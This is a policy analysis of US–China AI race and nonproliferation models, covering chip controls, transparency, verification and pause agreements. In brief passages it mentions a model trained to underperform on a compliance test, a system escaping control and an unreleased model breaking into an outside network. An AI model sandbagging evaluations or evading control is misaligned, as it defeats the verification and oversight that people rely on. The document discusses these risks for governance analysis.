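Because enriched uranium can be in only one place at a time, inspectors can look for a missing quantity and may still have time to recover it. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact and can easily make more copies. Once a developer publishes weights, nobody can recall every copy. An AI club would therefore have to prevent the first leak.

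Chips are easier to control than model weights because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Training a model takes far more computing power than using it to answer a single question. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the computing cost of training many frontier systems at about $100 million in 2024, and the cost of a single use at as little as a few cents. Chip controls can therefore stop most groups from training such a system, but they are less useful against a group that has stolen one and wants to use it on a small scale.

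Training an AI to any fixed level of ability also gets cheaper over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research on computer vision in which, every six months, better algorithms halve the computing power needed. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $6 million after two years and $100,000 after five, even if chips became no cheaper. Other kinds of AI may improve at a different rate. The leading states could stay ahead by spending more on newer systems, but a terrorist only needs a model that is dangerous enough. A nonproliferation agreement could therefore preserve the gap between states and still fail to keep a particular capability out of terrorists' hands. It would mainly give states time to prepare defences.

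AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons because companies and hospitals want the same general systems that armies do. Exporters would push for looser rules, as they did after the Cold War, when Western governments replaced their strict controls on sales to communist states with a weaker arrangement. But these civilian uses may also make it easier for a government caught training a prohibited AI system to stop, because it could call the system a commercial project. Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that a government caught pursuing a bomb is similarly more likely to back down if it can claim that its programme was always peaceful.

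Internet access to advanced models is the obvious counterpart to the NPT's offer of peaceful nuclear technology, and it could deliver many of the benefits without handing over the models' weights. But the supplier could cut off access during a dispute, and a country whose hospitals and tax offices depended on it would have little time to find a replacement. A trailing state would be wise to ask for access that the leader could not withdraw on its own, such as a copy running in a jointly controlled data centre, but that arrangement would make the weights harder to protect.

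## What models say about knowing who is ahead

Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty measure uranium and plutonium, which shows whether a state is keeping its promise but reveals little about the strength of its armed forces. Inspectors checking a limit on AI would find it harder to avoid learning a country's strength in AI, because the chips they would count are a large part of that strength.

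Evidence that a state is obeying agreed limits (transparency about compliance) helps an agreement, though collecting it has drawbacks. Evidence of how capable a state's AI systems are (transparency about strength) shows who is ahead. It can help or hinder an agreement, depending on what each government believed beforehand and how likely a lead is to bring victory.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

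*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams, which could be companies or countries, to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

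A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, a weak team can rarely make up the difference by dropping its precautions.

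With two teams, the winner's level of safety depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / 2e |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ / e |

These are equilibrium values, so neither team could do better by changing only its own choice. When the teams know nothing, they choose the same safety s and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. But half the time it would have won anyway, and it now wins with a riskier AI, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s is μ/(2e).

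A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer risks the stronger it is. A strong team will probably win without neglecting safety, and it would lose the prize it expects if there were a disaster. A weak team takes more risks but rarely wins.

When both capabilities are public, only the lead matters. If the leader chose a level of safety above Δ/e, its rival would gain by cutting safety further and overtaking it. A leader with a small lead therefore has to keep its level of safety low to stay ahead.

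When e is 1 and μ is 2, the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible pairs of teams, is zero if the teams know neither team's capability, one in three if each knows only its own, and five in twelve if each knows both teams' capabilities.

Suppose a leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival has 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If both capabilities are public, that choice would give the leader a score of 0.75, which the rival could beat with any safety level below 0.45. The leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3 so that the rival cannot win even with no precautions. This raises the chance of disaster to 70 percent.

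If the rival's capability is only 0.3, making capabilities public has the opposite effect. The chance of disaster is still 25 percent when capabilities are private, but it drops to zero when they are public, because the leader can see that nobody is close behind.

Publicity is worse on average in this example because it leads to a reckless winner more often. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When they are public, the winner is reckless whenever the two teams are close, however strong they both are. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/μ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/μ.

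Even in this model, the result depends on hostility. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when capabilities are private and 42 percent when they are public.

Total ignorance is the condition in the model closest to the veil of uncertainty, and it is always the safest of the three. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to total ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers who can compare their models with their rivals' on public tests are much less ignorant.

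### When public knowledge makes the race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the rule that decides who wins. In the earlier model, the slightest lead in score guarantees victory. In theirs, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57 percent of the time if m is 1, 86 percent if m is 6, and almost always if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one.

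With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when m, the decisiveness of the race, was above about 6, and safer when it was lower. Complete ignorance was at least as safe as private knowledge at any level of decisiveness.

Luck reduces the incentive to drop precautions. When luck matters little, two states that know they are close can each gain a lot by dropping them. When it matters more, the same sacrifice improves their chances only slightly, so both become much more careful. States that cannot see each other's capabilities respond less to luck. A weak state that does not know how far behind it is may keep taking risks in a race it would otherwise have given up, and luck sometimes lets it win.

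The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried giving the loser's precautions up to half the weight. This made the race more dangerous whatever the states knew, because taking precautions still slowed a state down, but more of the benefit now went to its rival. The researchers add that the loser is likely to be the weaker state, which tends to take less care. The reversal of the 2013 ranking of public and private knowledge comes from decisiveness, not from the loser's precautions.

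In AI, the conduct of the second-placed country surely matters, because its system could also escape control or help a terrorist. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to want its rival to be careful, and perhaps to teach it how.

It is harder to judge how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, and less so when researchers are still looking for an idea that works. Work on the atomic bomb began in the second situation and moved to the first. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results openly. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they had become much more secretive.

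AI development is only partly predictable. Companies can expect fairly steady gains from adding compute, but a new training method can still change who is ahead. In the model, governments act on what they believe, so officials who think a lead of a few months will become permanent will behave as if the race were decisive, even if they are wrong.

Neither model includes negotiations, but both describe what happens without an agreement, and so how much the two sides could gain from one. Suppose the capabilities are again 1.5 and 1.2, both are public, and enmity is 0.5. Without an agreement, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the expected payoffs are 0.6 for the leader and 0.3 for its rival. Both would gain by agreeing on complete safety, which would raise the leader's payoff to 1 and the rival's to 0.5.

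However, the rival would be tempted to cheat, because by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.7 it could win the race and expect a payoff of almost 0.7. Public knowledge of each side's strength makes this race more dangerous and a deal more valuable, but the deal holds only if each side's precautions can also be checked. If the rival's capability were 0.3, the leader would already be taking every precaution, so there would be no safety agreement left to make.

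### What disclosure does to bargaining

In Fearon's theory, talks fail when governments bluff or overestimate their chances, and both problems come from private information. Disclosing their strength should therefore help. But if a deal is valuable partly as insurance against losing, the state that is ahead also learns from disclosure how little insurance it needs.

Both effects appear in the square-root model that illustrated the veil argument. If one state's true chance of winning is 0.8 but both governments initially think the odds are even, learning the truth narrows the bargaining range by about a third and rules out an equal split.

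If instead each government starts out believing that its own chance is 0.8, no deal is possible until disclosure corrects one of them and opens up that narrower range. Disclosing the same fact therefore helps two governments that are both overconfident, although it hurts two that share the same uncertainty.

Overconfidence is probably the greater danger between the United States and China. Analysts already publish estimates of the American lead, so both governments must know a fair amount about released models. They know much less about each other's unreleased models and research plans, so each could assume that its own are better.

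Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the effects of bluffing. In October 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and give in to Soviet demands. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with 40 American ones.

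Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet missiles might have prevented this race. That is doubtful, because the bluff helps to explain only why the build-up began. The United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, and it built nearly all of them after it knew that it was ahead.

Governments also have good reasons to hide their real strength. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites research by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev on states that conceal their power, even when this may lead to war, because an opponent who knew about it could prepare a defence. The problem is severe for cyber weapons, because a government that demonstrated an AI system's ability to break into a rival's networks would also show the rival which weaknesses to repair.

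A government may gain more from learning what its rival would settle for than from learning who is ahead, as Hughes did by reading Japan's telegrams in 1921. This knowledge mostly gets better terms for the government that has it, and no government will volunteer what it would settle for.

### The price of checking compliance

Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreeing to the outcome in advance. States seldom do this, and the usual explanation is that they fear cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they wanted. They argue that states refuse such inspections because inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also see weaknesses that the other side could exploit.

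In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches it. The watching state offers better terms in exchange for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the lower value that states place on future benefits, the restrained state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given month, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects it in a month when it does not succeed. S is the value the agreement saves, which is the most the watching state can offer for compliance. G is the cheater's gain from success compared with its position if caught, and k is the monthly cost of the programme. The left side is the expected loss from discovery, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

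Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 0.2. If a secret programme has a 2 percent chance of success each month, the watching state needs at least about a 4 percent chance of detecting it each month, rising to about 31 percent if the programme's chance of success is 10 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is higher when a breakout would be quick or would greatly change the balance of power. Checking that a state has no nuclear weapons takes closer monitoring than checking that it has no more than a hundred, because a few extra bombs matter more to a state that has none.

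The security requirement limits how much inspectors can learn. If they learn so much that the watching state would do better to attack or race than to keep the agreement, the other state will not let them in. In the example, what they learn can improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict by at most a little less than the 10 units that the agreement saves. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is both revealing enough and safe enough. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, such a level would always exist in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

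Britain's behaviour between the world wars fits this. Spies and newspapers could track battleships, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft did need them, because civilian factories could switch to making military aircraft and conscripts could quickly fill out an army. France demanded inspections and Britain resisted them. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that British stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Inspections would have exposed the shortage, and ministers also feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

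Iraq faced the same problem, but the danger was to Saddam Hussein personally. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mainly at presidential palaces and offices of the Special Security Office. This agency hid the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide.

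Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without this trade-off. This is doubtful because the United States wanted to remove Saddam as well as his weapons. But the case still shows how a state can look guilty while complying, and why the weaker side has the most to fear from inspection.

Better inspection methods can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled over an American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time, which the United States eventually decided it could not accept either. In the second round, negotiators limited the most intrusive monitoring to a single production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

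Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the success of the 1972 limits on missile launchers after the 1964 freeze had failed, though the Soviet Union had also caught up a good deal by then.

### What current proposals would reveal

The measures that American and Chinese officials and analysts now discuss differ greatly in what they would show.

| Measure | Evidence of compliance | Evidence of strength |
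|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | None unless the sides also share results | Little if each side keeps its results |
| Incident notices | Little | Some, if a notice describes what a model did |
| Published benchmarks | Very little | A lot for released models, little for secret ones |
| Compute declarations | A lot if inspectors can check them | A lot |

Sharing test methods is the safest first step. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) suggests that the two countries compare how they organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Under this proposal, each side would withhold specialised knowledge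 in fields such as biology and the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data.

Two governments can share methods in this way without learning who is ahead. If both then ran the same test and exchanged scores, they would find out. An agreement that limited a dangerous capability could avoid most of this disclosure by having each side report only whether a model had crossed the agreed threshold, much as the missile sensor gave only a yes or a no. But a developer could submit a weaker version of its model or train the model to do badly on the test. Someone would have to confirm that the tested model was the real one, which probably requires access to its weights, and each side would worry that the tester might steal them.

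Incident notices are mainly warnings. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for them. A notice that covers only the danger and what the recipient should do about it need not reveal much about the sender's strength, but a fuller one might. For example, a government that reported how an unreleased model had broken into an outside network would show its rival what the model could do. This is a reason to expect late or vague notices about the most advanced systems.

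If the governments reported nothing over the channel, that would prove very little, because they may not know what has happened either. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China has more authority over its companies but divides supervision among several agencies.

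Published benchmarks, the scores that models get on standard tests, are almost purely evidence of strength. Companies publish them to attract customers, so they will keep appearing with or without a treaty. Because of them, the United States and China partly fit the version of the race models in which everyone knows who is ahead. That version is the dangerous one if the two countries are close and the race is decisive. Benchmarks are also poor evidence, because a company can train a model to do well on a particular test, and published scores don't cover models that developers keep secret.

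Compute declarations have the worst trade-off of the four, and the limits that would do the most to slow the race depend on them. To check a pause like the one Gan describes, inspectors would need a nearly complete count of each country's advanced chips, since a few hidden data centres could be enough for a breakout. That count would also be a fair measure of how much AI each country could build if the pause ended. American officials could use it to learn which chips had reached China despite export controls, and each side would have a list of the other's most valuable data centres. Some proposals would go further and open each side's AI research to the other.

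Satellites already reveal part of this. A government gives away less by declaring a site its rival has already photographed, so the trade-off is milder for the biggest sites than for small ones or for the work going on inside. A neutral inspectorate could keep the detailed figures and report only violations, but after what happened in Iraq, a government would have reason to suspect its rival had agents among the inspectors. Chips that reported only whether a training run had exceeded the limit would reveal less, but each country would have to trust the chip, and China would have particular reason to distrust one designed by an American company.

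## What models say about the size of the lead

In the race models, governments choose how careful to be but not whether to sign an agreement. Finke expects the incentive to sign a limit on AI to be sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next one. In three recent models, governments choose between an agreement and a race. The models' results differ on which government a large lead makes reluctant to sign, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how the agreement affects the lead.

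### Would a likely winner sign?

The simplest model is in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the 2025 paper by Onni Aarne and James Petrie on chips that could enforce an agreement. Cooperation is worth 1 to each state, and winning the race is worth U. Losing is worth nothing. A race ends in catastrophe with probability q, and that is also worth nothing to either state. A state that would win with probability p prefers the agreement if

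U(1 − q)p < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U and 0.1 for q. A government that valued resources in proportion to their quantity might put U between 2 and 10, and one that only wanted to keep what it had would put U near 1, so 1.5 is a compromise. They base q on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise that to 0.1 because the survey allowed for the possibility that states would cooperate, and because a race could also cause smaller disasters.

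| Value of winning (U) | Risk of catastrophe (q) | A state joins if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 74% |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 83% |

They conclude that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning may want to join the agreement. This is possible, but not with their suggested values, under which that state expects 1.08 from racing and only 1 from joining. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if it valued winning at less than about 1.39.

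The trailing state could also offer concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader. In this example the concessions could be small, because the leader needs only 8 percent more than an equal deal gives it. The trailing state expects 0.27 from racing, so it could give up well over that 8 percent and still do better than by racing.

If winning is worth twice as much as an equal deal, the same leader joins only when q is above 0.375, as in the earlier bargaining model based on Powell's work.

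Even a state that was certain to win would agree if the risk were high enough. By the condition above, this happens when q exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is one third if U is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/U, but that matches their own condition only when U is 2.

A government would probably rather lose to a rival state than see AI destroy everyone. In a model, treating defeat as better than that catastrophe makes racing more attractive, especially to the trailing state, because it is more likely to lose.

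### A moratorium that leaves the leader ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the trailing state is harder to persuade to pause. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race toward superintelligence. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. Pausing is completely safe but slower. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and if there is a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be greater than 1. In the harshest version of the model, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.

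If both states pause in this model, one of them still wins eventually, with the same odds as if both had raced. A pause therefore preserves the leader's advantage, whereas Aarne and Petrie's agreement is worth the same to both sides.

Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning if both states race or both pause, and that capability largely decides the result. If the leader races while its rival pauses, the leader's chance rises to about 95 percent. If the trailing state races while the leader pauses, the trailing state's chance rises from 20 percent to about 53 percent. The trailing state gains more than twice as much as the leader by abandoning the pause, so it will keep pausing only if it fears catastrophe much more than the leader does.

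With these settings, a state will keep to a mutual pause if C is at least 5.18r − 1, where r is its rival's chance of winning.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader keeps pausing if C is at least | Trailing state keeps pausing if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 3.14 |
| 95% | 0 | 3.92 |

Whether a large lead helps depends on how much both governments fear a catastrophe. If C is 2 and the states are equal, both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable, so each state must trust the other to pause. If the leader instead has a 95 percent chance of winning, it will pause whatever its rival does, so the trailing state will race. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. But if C is 5, the same lead makes a mutual pause the only stable outcome, because the leader has no reason to hurry and the trailing state is too afraid to race.

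Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a pause easier. For the same capability lead, doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the trailing state's threshold from 3.14 to about 1.35. This gives the veil argument some support, because the only change is that the lead decides the winner less reliably.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These are good evidence of growing concern, but they don't show whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be twice or five times as bad as winning would be good. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its 15 percent risk is a rough estimate from surveys of researchers.

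### What it costs to keep a pause

Gan models a state's decision whether to join an agreement and its later decision whether to cheat, using a scenario based on Plan A, a proposal for a US–China pause. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its payoffs are illustrative.

In one model, each government values survival at 1 and full strategic control at an additional 4. It expects half of that control if both states race or both pause. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

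| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both states pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: this state advances and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both states advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: this state pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both states prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would do even better by advancing alone, so monitoring has to remove that temptation. In the model, inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. If they discover it within the response window of w months, the other state restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only the race payoff of 1.0.

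The chance that a cheater escapes discovery for the whole window is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which means that mw must be at least 0.383. If the window is half as long, inspectors have to make discoveries twice as fast.

Monitoring at rate m lowers each state's payoff by 27m. Cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither state will accept a rate above about 0.056. At that rate, the window has to be at least 6.89 months long to deter cheating. If it is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each state's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

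At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months. A 32 percent chance of catching a breakout is then enough to deter it, because a cheater who is caught loses so much. But if a government tried a breakout anyway, it would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even the most monitoring that both states would pay for catches only 49 percent of breakouts, so governments that wanted better than even odds would refuse this agreement at the outset.

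### Why the agreement runs out

The trailing state in Gan's example is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. About 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas run out as the gap closes, and the trailing state is left with its own research, which is much slower.

During the pause, the capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore moves faster. After a year of pausing, the trailing state needs only 8.61 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.74. At month 18.9, its catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months, and voluntary cooperation is no longer possible in the example. In Powell's model, a shift in power breaks a deal. Here the visible gap never changes, so a government that watched only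 the gap would not see that cooperation was about to fail.

The date depends heavily on practical details. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, no agreement can start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement can last only until month 10.9. A verified promise by the trailing state to match the leader's safety research extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore worth more.

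The date also depends on counting the trailing state's breakout as a success once it passes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a trailing state that cheats from the first day passes the leader if nobody responds for the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts on schedule and reaches the model's final milestone first, at month 39.6. The breakout is a serious threat only if the trailing state can use its temporary lead, for example to attack. If only the final result matters, the breakout is much less of a threat to the leader, and the model overestimates how much monitoring the agreement needs.

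### A longer lead and a larger stake

Gan models several differences between the two countries. A capability gap gives the leader time to respond to a breakout, and unequal stakes make the trailing state more likely to attempt one.

| Situation | Window at the start (months) | Window needed (months) | Last month an agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Trailing state gets 41% of its progress from the leader | 7.6 | 6.89 | 2.5 |
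| Trailing state has equal compute but is six months behind | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never |
| Equal capability and compute, and a 12-month advance is decisive | 12.0 | 6.89 | 12.4 |
| Leader expects 55% of control | 12.0 | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60% of control | 12.0 | 11.15 | 2.9 |

A trailing state with as much compute as the leader can do its own research just as fast. The leader took six months to make the progress that separates them, but it had fewer chips then. With today's chips, the trailing state could make the same progress in 4.4 months. Deterring a breakout that fast would cost each side about 2.35, well above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so the agreement can't begin. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could begin, because it would only require that a breakout take at least 3.45 months.

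When two states have equal capability, a cheater has no gap to close, so a secret advance puts it ahead immediately. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is harmless. In the example, no agreement is possible if a six-month lead is decisive, but one can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months.

Gan also calculates the minimum lead needed for an agreement to start if the trailing state relies entirely on its own research. The leader must be at least 11.6 months ahead of a rival with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter. Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months, which would fall just short against a rival with half of America's compute. These results support the idea that a bigger gap helps, but for a different reason than the leverage argument gives. Without pressuring anyone, the leader can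 risk a pause because it would have time to react.

The stakes, by contrast, make agreement harder as the lead grows. Because Gan's agreement preserves expected shares of control, a leader's share of 60 percent lowers the value of cooperation to the trailing state from 2.5 to 2.14, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The trailing state is therefore more tempted to cheat and, because it gains less from cooperating, will pay less for monitoring. By the same formulas, the agreement can't start once the leader's share reaches about 62 percent.

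A longer lead would probably also give the leader a larger expected share of control, but Gan does not link the two. Combining his formulas shows that, against a rival with half the leader's compute and no help from the leader's ideas, an agreement requires a lead of 7.3 months if both expect equal control, about 11.3 months if the leader expects 55 percent, and 17.7 months if it expects 60 percent. Increasing the lead from seven months to eleven would therefore make an agreement harder to reach if it also convinced both governments that the leader would get 60 percent of control.

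### Equal shares or existing shares

Gan's payoffs can also show how the terms of a deal affect a leader's willingness to sign. He does not make this comparison himself, and the arithmetic below ignores the cost of monitoring. Let x be the share of control that the leader expects from a race. If the race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, it is worth

0.6 × (1 + 4x) − 0.8 = 2.4x − 0.2

to the leader. If the risk is 20 percent, the race is worth 3.2x. An agreement that gives both states equal control is worth 2.5. One that preserves existing shares is worth 3.6x + 0.7.

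| Leader's expected share (x) | Race at 40% risk | Race at 20% risk | Equal shares | Existing shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.86 |
| 0.8 | 1.72 | 2.56 | 2.50 | 3.58 |
| 0.95 | 2.08 | 3.04 | 2.50 | 4.12 |

At 40 percent risk, the leader prefers an equal agreement to a mutual race however far ahead it is, because even complete control would be worth only 2.2. At 20 percent risk, it refuses equal terms once its expected share passes about 78 percent. At either level of risk, the leader prefers a deal that preserves existing shares to a mutual race, and the deal's advantage over the race grows with its lead.

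A leader that refuses equal terms may accept terms only slightly better than equal. If it expects 80 percent of control and the risk is 20 percent, it will accept an agreement that gives it about 52 percent, and the trailing state would gain from that agreement too. As in Fearon's model, a larger lead changes the terms each side will accept but still leaves some deals possible.

But a trailing state that is far behind may not race at all. At 40 percent risk, if it expects less than a third of control, racing is worth less to it than the 0.6 it gets by waiting. The leader can then expect to advance alone and get 3.2, so it will refuse an equal agreement and sign only if it gets about 69 percent of control. Equal terms would also be hard to enforce, because a trailing state that would rather wait than race can't credibly threaten to resume racing if the leader cheats.

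When the leader's advantage is smaller, giving up some of it can make an agreement last longer. Suppose the leader expects a race to give it 60 percent of control but agrees to an equal split, and both sides again have to pay for monitoring. The trailing state then has less reason to cheat, and the window the two states need falls from 11.15 months to about 7.2. The agreement can hold until about month 17, compared with month 2.9 if the leader kept its full advantage.

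### If the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

Gan assumes that each state would most like to advance alone, then to pause together, then to race, and would least like to pause while its rival advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring, each state does better by advancing no matter what the other does.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would also bring severe risks of great-power war and loss of control. A state that cares most about survival should then prefer a mutual pause even to advancing alone, but it would still need to trust its rival to pause too.

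*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, gives a threshold for the risk of catastrophe above which neither state wants to break a mutual pause. If a catastrophe is D times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + D), which is 50 percent if D is 1 and 10 percent if D is 9. The threshold does not depend on either state's chance of winning. However, if the risk is low enough, a state that is favoured to win may prefer racing to a mutual pause. It would then have no reason to join a pause, even with better monitoring.

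Gan's example would change in the same way if a state advancing alone faced a risk above 34 percent instead of 20 percent. Cooperation would then be worth more than a breakout, and the states would need monitoring only to reassure each other.

In Gan's model, a more dangerous race gives states more to gain from cooperating, but it can also make retaliation too risky. In the scenario behind the model, a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, and its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat believable, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the states gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until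 month 0.1.

Equality alone doesn't produce cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries, so neither has a lead. Both tend to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived downsides of rushing. Cooperation becomes more stable when those downsides are greater, but both countries may still choose to race.

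These models all treat a country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government also has to think about the next election, which may reward policies that hurt the country in the long run. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from a pause, before subtracting the cost of monitoring, and 0.6 of that is money it saves by not developing stronger systems. An AI company might see the same saving as lost business and lobby against the agreement.

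## The proposal to widen the American lead first and negotiate afterwards

In Gan's model, a longer lead helps an agreement because it gives the leader time to respond to a breakout. Several American proposals would also use the lead as leverage. They would widen it by keeping advanced chips from China, in the belief that China would then cooperate on better terms for the United States. Political scientists had worked out most of the theory behind the leverage argument by 2001.

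### Why a stronger side might get more agreements

States usually join an agreement because they expect to be better off than before. In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber argued that a state may also join one that leaves it worse off. Powerful states that can cooperate without it have what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, and they can change its situation whether or not it consents. When the United States and Canada agreed on free trade in 1988, Mexico had to choose between joining them and losing investment to them. In Gruber's account, it joined although it would have preferred no agreement at all.

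Some invented numbers show how this might work with China:

| Situation | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Today's close race | 10 |
| An unequal agreement that both sides keep | 6 |
| A race from far behind | 3 |
| An unequal agreement that the United States breaks | 0 |

China would refuse the unequal agreement today because it values the close race more. If the United States pulled far ahead, a close race would no longer be possible, and China would prefer the unequal agreement, which it values at 6, to racing from far behind, which it values at 3.

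Andrew Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000) models the hawkish view that states arm to win concessions. If both sides know which of them can better afford an arms race, the weaker one does best to concede before the race starts. They race when the weaker side doubts the stronger one's means or determination, and the stronger side's buildup can then persuade the weaker one to settle.

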